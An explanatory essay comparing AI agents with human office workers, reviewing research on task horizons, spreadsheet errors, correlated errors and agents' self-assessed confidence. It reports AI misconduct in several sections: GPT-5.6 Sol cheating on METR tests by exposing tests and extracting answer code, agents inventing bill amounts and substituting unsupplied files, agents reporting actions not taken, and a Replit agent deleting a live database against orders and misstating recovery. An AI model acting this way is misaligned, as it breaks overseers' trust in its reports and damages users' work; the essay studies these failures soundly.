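An agent's time horizon may be much shorter for office work than for software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. According to METR's note on limitations, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at interpreting what was on the screen. If that ratio still held, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for such work. The ratio comes from 2025 models, and agents may since have improved faster at using a screen than at programming.

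METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, a computer can score them, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, though their results improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. Closing the accounts would score high for messiness if suppliers sent corrections throughout the two days.

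The human times used to measure a horizon are closer to a newcomer's than to an experienced employee's. When METR gave outside contractors real faults to fix in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents succeeded as often as METR would expect from the contractors' times, and less often than the maintainers' times would suggest. If accounting is similar, a query that the manager's accountant settles in 20 minutes could be as hard for an agent as a two-to-six-hour task in METR's tests. Giving the agent the firm's past correspondence and notes might reduce this difference.

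### Too few long tasks, and agents that cheat

METR's estimates have become less certain as agents have improved. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original suite, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them, and none is longer than 30 hours.

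A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon a lot. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR's public tasks are removed, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, all on publicly known topics, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, even by accident.

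Cheating made a still larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the tests its work had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate depends on how METR scores these runs:

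| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures could make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Any cheating that METR missed would make the horizon too long. A run in which the model finds the answer key gives the manager no evidence that it can do next month's accounts, which won't come with an answer key.

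## What mistakes do agents and people make in the same work?

Many of the errors an agent makes in monthly accounts are ones an accountant might also make, such as misreading an instruction or choosing the wrong accounting treatment. But some agents that couldn't read a document have filled a spreadsheet with invented figures, which a manager who checks only the arithmetic would not notice.

### Recording people and agents at work

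*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 people with four agents on the same 16 tasks. The tasks required data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, skills that many office jobs need. One task was to check attendance records, and another was to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers with relevant training and experience, who could use any software they liked, including AI. The agents, all from 2024 or 2025, were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4.

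A program recorded each freelancer's clicks and key presses and took a screenshot with each one. The researchers had similar logs for the agents. To compare the two, they divided each recording wherever the screen changed a lot. A language model then merged neighbouring segments that served the same purpose and wrote a short description of each step's goal, such as "apply formatting to data sheet". The model also matched the steps in each person's workflow to those in an agent's, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

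People and agents shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. This probably overstates the similarity, because the descriptions of the steps often repeated the original instructions even when the agent had done something else. One step was described as writing a program to extract data from five receipts, but the agent had made up five entries.

The methods within each step differed much more. Agents had a program-use rate of 93.8%, and wrote code even to make slides or design a logo. People mostly used visual applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. A person making a slide by hand sees each change immediately, while an agent using code has to open the result to check it. This may be why the agents paid less attention to appearance. Two-thirds of the people who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, but none of the agents did.

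A program scored the results at several checkpoints in each task. Wang and colleagues report that agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. Most agents still reached the end of the task, so a finished file did not show that the agent had succeeded.

On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time than people. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These amounts don't include the time someone would need to check the work and redo the failures. The freelancers who gave a whole task to an AI tool took 17.7% longer than those who worked without AI, partly because they had to check and debug the results. But that figure comes from only about three people, who may have had less expertise to begin with.

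### Invented figures and substituted files

People easily read the scanned bills, but the agents had trouble with them. One agent made up plausible amounts and put them in an Excel file without saying so anywhere, even in its written reasoning. In another task, the agent couldn't extract figures from the companies' annual reports that the user had supplied as PDFs, so it searched the web for the companies' reports and used those instead. This might do no harm when the reports are public, but a web search can't replace a firm's private invoices.

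Wang and colleagues suggest that some training rewards agents for producing an output without checking how they produced it, but they did not test this explanation. When they gave an agent a description of how a person had done the task, it looked at the bills one at a time and entered the correct figures, so difficulty reading the bills was not the whole problem. This is a single example, but it shows that an agent may invent data in a task that it could have done properly with better instructions.

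Other errors by the agents were more ordinary. Some agents grouped entries by date without being asked, and many failed to convert their work into Word or PowerPoint files. The study describes the agents' errors in much more detail than the freelancers', so it is better evidence of what agents get wrong than of how their errors differ from people's.

### Errors in financial spreadsheets

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on work closer to the manager's. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an agent must build a financial spreadsheet from instructions and data. The hardest would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The researchers tested 20 agents, which combined eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with several kinds of harness.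 Each agent attempted each task once.

The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks. To pass, a spreadsheet had to get every answer right and meet nearly all of a long list of professional standards, such as stating units and keeping formulas easy to follow. Judged on correct answers alone, the best agent passed 59% of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty and 45% of the hardest.

Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt that had a wrong answer and assigned it to one of five causes.

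| Cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical fault | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Error in building the model | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
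| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

The causes of wrong attempts differed between stronger and weaker agents. Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of wrong attempts by the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models, and faults in building or delivering the work caused 13%. For the eight agents that used Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen models, the figures were 52% and 47%.

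These are shares of the failures, so they don't mean that stronger agents misread more often. If a weaker agent got 60 tasks wrong and a stronger one got 40 wrong, the shares above would give the weaker agent about 31 errors of reading or judgment and 28 of building or delivery, and the stronger one about 34 and 5. The real agents seem to follow this pattern, since Poeltl and colleagues conclude that the stronger ones make far fewer building and delivery errors but no fewer errors of reading and judgment.

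This makes the remaining errors harder to find. A blank cell or an error message is easy to see, but a spreadsheet that counts everyone's salary twice looks finished. The agents' own checks often didn't help. In dozens of the spreadsheets, a summary cell showed "OK" even though some of the checks it summarized had stopped working.

Poeltl and colleagues give no pass rate for people. They argue that it would depend too much on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. But other research shows that people make many spreadsheet errors. Raymond Panko's review *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, first published in 1998 and later updated, reports that auditors found errors in about nine out of ten of the working spreadsheets they examined, although people typically got only a few per cent of cells wrong. Small risks add up across a spreadsheet.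 If each of 100 formulas has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 63%.

Panko's nine out of ten isn't directly comparable with the agents' failure rates. Auditors may count an error anywhere in a spreadsheet, while an agent fails on accuracy only if one of its final answers is wrong or it has typed in an answer instead of calculating it. An agent's failure rate also depends on how many answers a task requires. One task in MBABench-2.0 has 130 questions, so an agent with an independent 99% chance of answering each correctly would get them all right only 27% of the time.

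The kinds of error are easier to compare. Panko distinguished mechanical errors, such as typing the wrong number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell, from errors of logic and from omissions. Agents make all three. One agent entered a payroll-tax payment as money coming in, and another left out the last loan payment. Based on the 13% figure, such errors seem to cause few of the stronger agents' failures, but the two sets of categories differ too much to tell whether people make these errors more often.

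### Freelance projects and users' complaints

Much paid work, unlike a spreadsheet, has no answer that a computer can check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that uses real freelance projects, from architectural drawings to animated videos. The test has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

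When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the best score had risen to 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that score for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase may be due to better harnesses rather than better models, because the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the results, used stronger harnesses than before.

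The evaluators rejected the 2025 agents' work for several reasons. Some files were corrupt or empty, and some projects had parts missing. Other work was complete but looked amateurish or was inconsistent, such as a house that looked different from one drawing to the next. The missing parts and corrupt files resemble the delivery faults common among the weaker spreadsheet agents.

The right comparison for the 16.1% is how often a second freelancer would match the first one's standard, which the test does not measure. That rate would be below 100%, because the second freelancer would sometimes do worse. If two freelancers were equally good and the evaluators always preferred one piece of work to the other, each would match the other's standard only half the time.

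People who use agents every day also complain about problems that no benchmark measures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on eight Reddit forums. They focused on how agents went about their work, so they excluded cases in which an agent wasn't capable of the task. They defined 23 categories of failure, and a language model found 6,623 examples in 4,367 of the posts.

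In the largest category, with 15.4% of the examples, agents kept running without making progress. One user wrote that an agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. The next largest categories were ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from an agreed plan or other expected course of work (11.5%), and reporting actions the agent had not taken (10.3%).

These percentages describe complaints and don't measure how often agents fail. People are more likely to post about a failure that surprised or annoyed them, and many of the posts came from programming forums. Mittal and colleagues measured the effect of this bias by describing the same categories to 73 experienced users and asking which they had encountered. A failure's frequency on Reddit had almost no relation to the share of users who had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Excessive flattery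 or apology made up only 1.3% of the Reddit examples, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, so the survey's ranking is also rough.

### How much damage an error does

The users in the survey also rated how serious each failure would be and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they considered more serious tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice (rank correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as the most serious.

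Lack of experience could explain part of this relationship. Raters who had seen a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than raters who considered it plausible but had never seen it. Only 5 of 17 raters had seen an agent bypass a security control, and only 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information. These failures may have seemed more serious and harder to notice partly because most raters had to imagine them.

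Some losses are serious. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit then began to separate its customers' development databases from their live ones.

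People have caused similar losses. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair a copy of the company's main database. He deleted the data on the main server because he thought he was working on the copy. GitLab lost about six hours of database changes and found that several of its backup systems did not work. People can also make expensive mistakes without deleting anything. Poeltl and colleagues describe how, in 2008, an unclear spreadsheet led a junior associate to make Barclays buy 179 more Lehman Brothers assets than it intended.

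The engineer meant to delete data but chose the wrong server, while the agent deleted data after being told to change nothing. In both cases, the damage was possible because whoever was doing the work could erase live data. Individual cases like these can't show whether agents or people cause such losses more often. To find out, we would have to count the losses each causes over the same amount of similar work, with the same permissions. The manager can limit the damage from either by not letting whoever reconciles the accounts delete records or make payments.

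### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In Reason's terms, the GitLab engineer made a slip, because his plan was right but he carried it out in the wrong place. Agents' errors are harder to classify, because the difference between a slip and a mistake depends on what someone meant to do. A clerk who types the wrong amount can say which amount he meant, but an agent's written reasoning gives only some evidence of its plan. The agent that made up the bills, for example, never mentioned doing so. The table therefore gives each agent error the label a similar error would get if a person made it.

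| What the agent did | Closest human error |
|---|---|
| Entered a tax payment as money coming in | Slip |
| Left out the last loan payment | Slip or lapse |
| Compared two profit figures with different definitions | Mistake |
| Paid a full month's salary twice a month | Mistake, or a slip in reading |
| Invented the amounts on bills | None of the three |
| Used other reports instead of the supplied ones | None of the three |
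| Kept repeating itself without making progress | None of the three |

Most of the errors in the stronger agents' spreadsheets are closest to mistakes, though some may be more like slips. An agent that pays salaries twice may have a wrong idea of what the instruction means, or it may have misread the instruction just that once. Repeating the task would help to tell these apart, because a wrong idea should produce the same error again. Poeltl and colleagues recorded only one attempt per task, so we can't tell from their results how many of the misreadings would recur.

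It is also hard to tell whether an agent has had a lapse, meaning a failure of memory. When an agent abandons an agreed plan, the plan may still be in the model's input, so the agent may not have forgotten it. In other cases the plan is gone, because some harnesses shorten the record of earlier work when it gets too long. The manager could fix that by having the agent keep its plan in a file and reread it, much as a clerk might use a checklist.

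Inventing the figures on a bill doesn't fit any of the three types. An employer would call a clerk who did this dishonest, and Reason separated deliberate rule-breaking from errors, calling it a *violation*. Substitution can also be a violation, as when someone takes a shortcut that the instructions rule out. One of the spreadsheet tasks required a financial model with a separate calculation for every day of ten years, but an agent using the Kimi K3 model built a monthly approximation. This behaviour resembles a violation, but it doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive anyone.

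Recalculating the totals can catch arithmetic slips, and clearer instructions can prevent some misreadings. Neither helps with invented figures, which can still add up. The manager can catch those only by comparing a sample of the entries with the original bills, including entries that look normal.

### Do agents share each other's errors?

The manager might ask a second agent to check the first one's accounts. How much this helps depends on whether the two agents tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses are correlated, the chance is higher:

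chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. If m is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the share that both reviewers miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Adding the second reviewer therefore reduces the share of missed faults from 20% to 12%. If their misses were uncorrelated, it would fall to 4%.

Two studies from 2025 found that language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when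 from different companies.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Choosing a checking agent from a different company may therefore help less than the manager would hope.

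Neither study shows how strongly the errors of today's agents are correlated over a long task. The spreadsheet benchmark gives some newer but mixed evidence. In one task, seven agents misread the question in the same way. It asked for the change in cash, which was 26.4 million, but they reported a balance of 933.6 million. Without human attempts at the task, there is no way to tell whether the agents share a weakness or people would misread the question too.

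The evidence on biased judging is more encouraging. Most of the professional standards in the benchmark need a judge, and Poeltl and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, then had Claude Fable 5.1 re-mark 303 of the spreadsheets. A GPT-based agent beat a Claude-based agent by 11.28 points with the GPT judge and 11.58 with the Claude judge. Neither judge therefore seemed to favour its own company's model, though both could still overlook the same faults.

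A person may be a better second reviewer than another agent. In the document search, people's failures overlapped less with the best agent's (a kappa of 0.24) than similarly accurate models' failures did with each other (about 0.43). Kappa equals the correlation between two reviewers' failures when they are equally accurate. If reviewers each missed 20% of faults and their misses overlapped to the same degree, two agents would both miss about 11% of faults, and a person and an agent about 8%. That is still about twice the 4% that two reviewers would both miss if their misses were independent.

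Models that predict physical events show a similar pattern. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, tested three vision models on predicting whether two objects in a short video would touch. The best model was right 73.2% of the time and people were right 74.2% of the time. The researchers measured shared errors by dividing the number of videos that both members of a pair got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. This ratio averaged 0.41 for pairs of models and 0.26 for a model and people. Unrelated errors would have given about 0.17, so the models shared some errors with people but more with each other. These were not language models, and they answered only one kind of question, so the study is weak evidence about agents doing office work.

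### Who caught whose errors in an X-ray experiment

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records how a scientist and a team of agents corrected each other while mapping samples of tiny crystals at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A lead agent passed the scientist's requests to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and wrote reports. The agents mainly used Claude Opus 4.8.

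Afterwards, another Claude model went through all the messages to identify each corrected error, who introduced it and who first caught it. It found 392 corrections across three sessions and more than 50 hours of work.

| | Errors introduced | Errors caught first |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 (5%) | 57 (15%) |
| Lead agent | 190 (48%) | 176 (45%) |
| Four specialist agents | 145 (37%) | 159 (41%) |
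| Not identified | 36 (9%) | none |

The scientist introduced few errors but also wrote much less than the agents did. The scientist made fewer than half as many errors per message as the lead agent, but about 30 times as many for the same amount of text. Neither rate is a fair comparison, because a one-line request and a page of analysis offer very different opportunities for error.

The scientist and the agents made different kinds of errors. Luthra and colleagues describe the scientist's errors as mostly slips, misreadings of status and inaccurate estimates. The scientist gave the wrong folder for some data, entered a value that was wrong by a factor of ten and once said there was no data yet when there was. Agents caught nearly all of the scientist's errors by checking files and calculations. The agents' errors included wrong diagnoses, misread results and false claims about settings.

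The scientist often caught errors by looking at the results. In the third session, the scientist set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was there without checking that it worked. A plot showed that the measurements were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and one of the specialists then corrected the program. The scientist also noticed when the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and when the analysis had reported directions for crystals that gave no valid signal.

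This case study covers one scientist and one team of agents, and a different team might divide the work differently. The record also depends on a model's reading of the messages. A human annotator who checked samples of the model's reconstructed chains of events confirmed between 62% and 86% of them. More importantly, the 392 recorded errors include only those that someone caught, so the study can't show how many errors the scientist and all the agents missed.

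The agents did catch many of each other's errors even though they mostly used the same model, partly because they had different information. In the second session, the lead agent had less room for the record of its work, so the harness condensed it 21 times. The specialists corrected many of the lead agent's statements about programs they were running themselves. If the manager uses one agent to check another, she should therefore give the checking agent the original invoices and bank records, not just the first agent's summary.

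## Can agents tell when they will fail?

A manager could check much less of an agent's work if the agent flagged the parts it had probably got wrong. Current agents do this unreliably. On hard tasks, they usually predict a much higher success rate than they achieve. Their confidence is a fairly good guide to which web searches have failed, but a poor one for software repairs.

### Before, during and after the work

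An agent can estimate its chance of success before, during or after a task. An estimate made before the agent starts on the accounts could help the manager decide whether to give them to a person instead. An estimate made during the work could be a reason to stop a run that is going badly, and one made afterwards could help her choose which results to check.

The agent also has different information at each stage. At the start it has only the instructions and the files. Halfway through it has some results, but it may still change its approach. At the end it has the finished work, which can look right even when it is wrong.

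The manager needs discrimination as well as calibration for all three decisions. Suppose two agents each do ten reconciliations, get six right, and report their confidence in each of the ten.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five results with higher confidence | 90% each, three right | 95% each, all five right |
| Five results with lower confidence | 30% each, three right | 85% each, one right |
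| Average confidence | 60% | 90% |
| Actual success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The first agent's average confidence matches its success rate only because it is overconfident about five results and underconfident about the other five. If the manager checks the five with lower confidence, she finds two of the four errors, no better than checking five at random. The second agent overestimates its success rate by 30 percentage points, but checking its five less confident results finds all four errors. Once she has a record of its past work, she can correct for the overestimate, but no adjustment to the first agent's figures would show her where its errors are.

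### Estimates before and after a software repair

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading models of late 2025 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. The average task requires changing about 107 lines of code across four files. One agent attempted each task, and separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance that the first agent would succeed or had succeeded.

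The agents that estimated beforehand had the problem description and the existing code. Those that estimated afterwards also had the finished repair, and some of them had instructions to look for bugs first. None of the estimating agents could run the code or its tests. The table gives their average estimates, some of which may be off by a point because of rounding.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
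|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

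All three models greatly overestimated their success at every stage. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap. It succeeded on 22% of the tasks but predicted 77% success after the work and 99% before it. Predictions that high on nearly every task can show almost no difference between easier and harder ones.

The estimates made beforehand were slightly better at telling successes from failures than the ordinary reviews, even though the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest this is because a plausible repair reassures a reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimate beforehand was only 45% because the agent wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. The reviewer judged the finished code sound and put its chance of success at 82%, but the repair failed.

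The advantage of estimating early is too small to rely on. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for discrimination (how well its estimates separated successes from failures) was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The results better support the conclusion that reading the finished repair didn't help much.

All three models were best calibrated when they looked for bugs. In one example, a one-line repair to a library catalogue added a missing field, and the ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in the repair. The reviewer that looked for bugs correctly judged that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the repair a 25% chance of working.

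For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction to look for bugs seems to have just made the reviewer more pessimistic in general. It lowered confidence by 12 points on failed repairs and 11 on successful ones. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by mathematically adjusting the ordinary estimates to fit the known results. That reduced the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success rate to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug-hunting reviews. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, which would make the warnings more useful, but the difference could be due to chance. Looking for bugs also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

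A model from another company wouldn't necessarily judge an agent's work more realistically. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both more confident in GPT's repairs than in Gemini's. The reviewer was overconfident in every combination, so a preference for its own work can't explain the problem.

### Are newer models better judges of themselves?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared several generations of Llama, GPT and Claude models. Each model estimated how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

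Newer and larger Llama and GPT models were generally no better than earlier ones at telling when they would fail. Claude models became steadily less overconfident as their general ability increased, and they also seemed to get better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Most of them were still worse at making this distinction than several Llama and GPT models. In later tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the Claude family was the best calibrated.

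Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' written reasoning in this experiment, since a model that reasons first can solve a short task before it estimates its chance of success. An agent in ordinary use might predict better because it can reason first. But in their experiment on longer tasks, the models that were allowed to reason predicted their success no better than the others did.

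### What overconfidence costs

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their estimates. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, chosen so that the model could do about half of them. The model earned $1 for each job it completed successfully and lost $1 for each one it failed. It could see how its earlier jobs had turned out.

All the models still overestimated their chances at the ninth job. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose even though it didn't get better at telling which jobs it could do. It already had some ability to tell them apart, but a model that accepts every job doesn't use that ability. A model that accepts half the jobs and succeeds at 60% of those earns an average of 10 cents per offer.

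The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates and some dislike of risk. Their poor choices therefore came mainly from the estimates. Suppose that an error in the accounts costs £10 to put right, while asking the manager costs £5 of her time and always prevents the error. An agent should then ask whenever

(1 − p) × £10 > £5

where p is its chance of success without help. An agent that puts p at 77% expects to lose £2.30 by going ahead, so it doesn't ask. If its real chance is 22%, going ahead costs an average of £7.80, and it should have asked.

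Over 100 such tasks, the overconfident agent costs the manager £780. An agent that knew only its average success rate would ask every time, which costs £500. An agent that could also tell exactly which tasks it would fail would ask only about those 78, which costs £390. Better calibration therefore saves £280, and perfect discrimination would save another £110. The manager can get the first saving herself by checking the agent's record and requiring it to ask every time. But an agent that asks about everything saves her little work, so she might as well give these tasks to a person.

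The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* gives two possible reasons why models state wrong answers confidently. A model may fail to detect that an answer is doubtful, or its training to please users may lead it to hide the doubt. The job offers are some evidence for the first explanation, because models that inflated their estimates only to please would probably have turned down more of the jobs they were going to fail.

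### Confidence during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also had agents estimate their chance of success when a repair was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. The falling estimates did not help identify repairs that would fail, because confidence fell slightly more on those that succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the repair succeeded.

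Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every action in 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. At first, the Sonnet models got better at telling which tasks they would solve, because their confidence rose quickly on those tasks. They then got worse at it as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too.

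The two experiments may disagree because they used different models and tasks, or because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to judge its progress. So a manager can't assume that rising or falling confidence means much without testing it on her own agent.

The results are clearer for web search. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on questions that often took more than a dozen steps of searching and reading. After an agent finished, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average discrimination score of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the statistical measures they tried scored above 0.60.

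Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents changing direction. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches that used different combinations of the clues. The fourth search led to the right person, and the agent's confidence rose to 95%. Stopping the run at 55% would have lost a correct answer. On the English-language web questions, agents explicitly changed direction in 87% of runs, an average of 8.5 times per run.

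The agents were still badly overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but they went on to answer only 31% of the questions correctly. By the end, it had fallen to 65%. The final confidence scores could nevertheless help someone decide which answers to check. Checking every answer with a score below 90% would catch 76% of the wrong answers, and 88% of the answers checked would be wrong. Li and colleagues found that restarting after a low final confidence score produced more correct answers than making the agent stop and reconsider midway, for a similar number of steps.

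These results contradict the prediction, drawn from Schneier and Sanders's essay, that an agent's confidence would separate successes from failures no better than chance. But the results for repairs in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment come close to confirming it. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, three of the models in Li and colleagues' study scored between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end, so the difference isn't simply between searching and coding.

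One likely reason is that the command-line agents could run programs and see the results, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code. The models and tasks also differed, so confirming this would require an experiment that varies only the ability to run code. If the explanation is right, the manager should let her agent test its totals against the bank statement before she asks how confident it is.

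### Training an agent to predict failure

Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. At every step, the agent chose an action and gave its confidence that it would complete the task. Part of its reward was a Brier score, calculated as one minus the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure). The average score is highest when the agent reports its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, reporting 20% gives an average score of 0.84, while reporting 80% gives 0.48.

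After the agent was trained on recorded runs, its discrimination rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the environment. But a simple rule that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and did at least as well as the trained agent on the household tasks and text games.

Hathidara warns that confidence estimates can seem to predict failure when they only track how many steps an agent has taken. Suppose that successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones take 50. A rule that lowers the estimate at every step, whatever the agent is doing, would have a discrimination score of about 0.90 across all steps, because most steps in failed runs come after successful runs have ended. But at step five, it would give the same estimate to a run that will succeed and one that will fail. The same effect may have raised other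 scores, including those for web searches, if failed runs tended to be longer.

The training taught the agent more than how to count steps. When Hathidara removed the part of its confidence that step count and output length could explain, discrimination was still between 0.63 and 0.81. In another experiment, the agent trained while doing the household tasks. Its discrimination over the first three steps, where counting steps barely helps, rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward version. The typical gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of that drop came from the agent learning to report low confidence in general, because it rarely succeeded.

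After training, the agent was better at recognising which household tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. In the text games, it improved somewhat at both. This kind of training could help the manager decide which jobs to give to a person, but it would help less if the agent reconciled the same account three times and she had to choose the best result. The evidence comes from a small model that completed only about a fifth of the household tasks, so training might affect a leading model differently.

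### Models released in 2026

Some later models still overestimate themselves. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, then score their own work out of 100, and compared these scores with the results of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average, and their ratings had little relation to how well they had done on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50 on the hidden tests.

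Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually rated itself more than 10 points too low. Its average score was about 97, so it had almost no room to overestimate. But on one large program, both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed serious failures, rating themselves at about 70 when they actually scored 7 and 14.5.

These scores are preliminary, and asking how well the work went is different from asking about the chance of success. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but on predicting how long tasks would take them. These agents tended to overestimate the time, whereas people usually underestimate it, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy.

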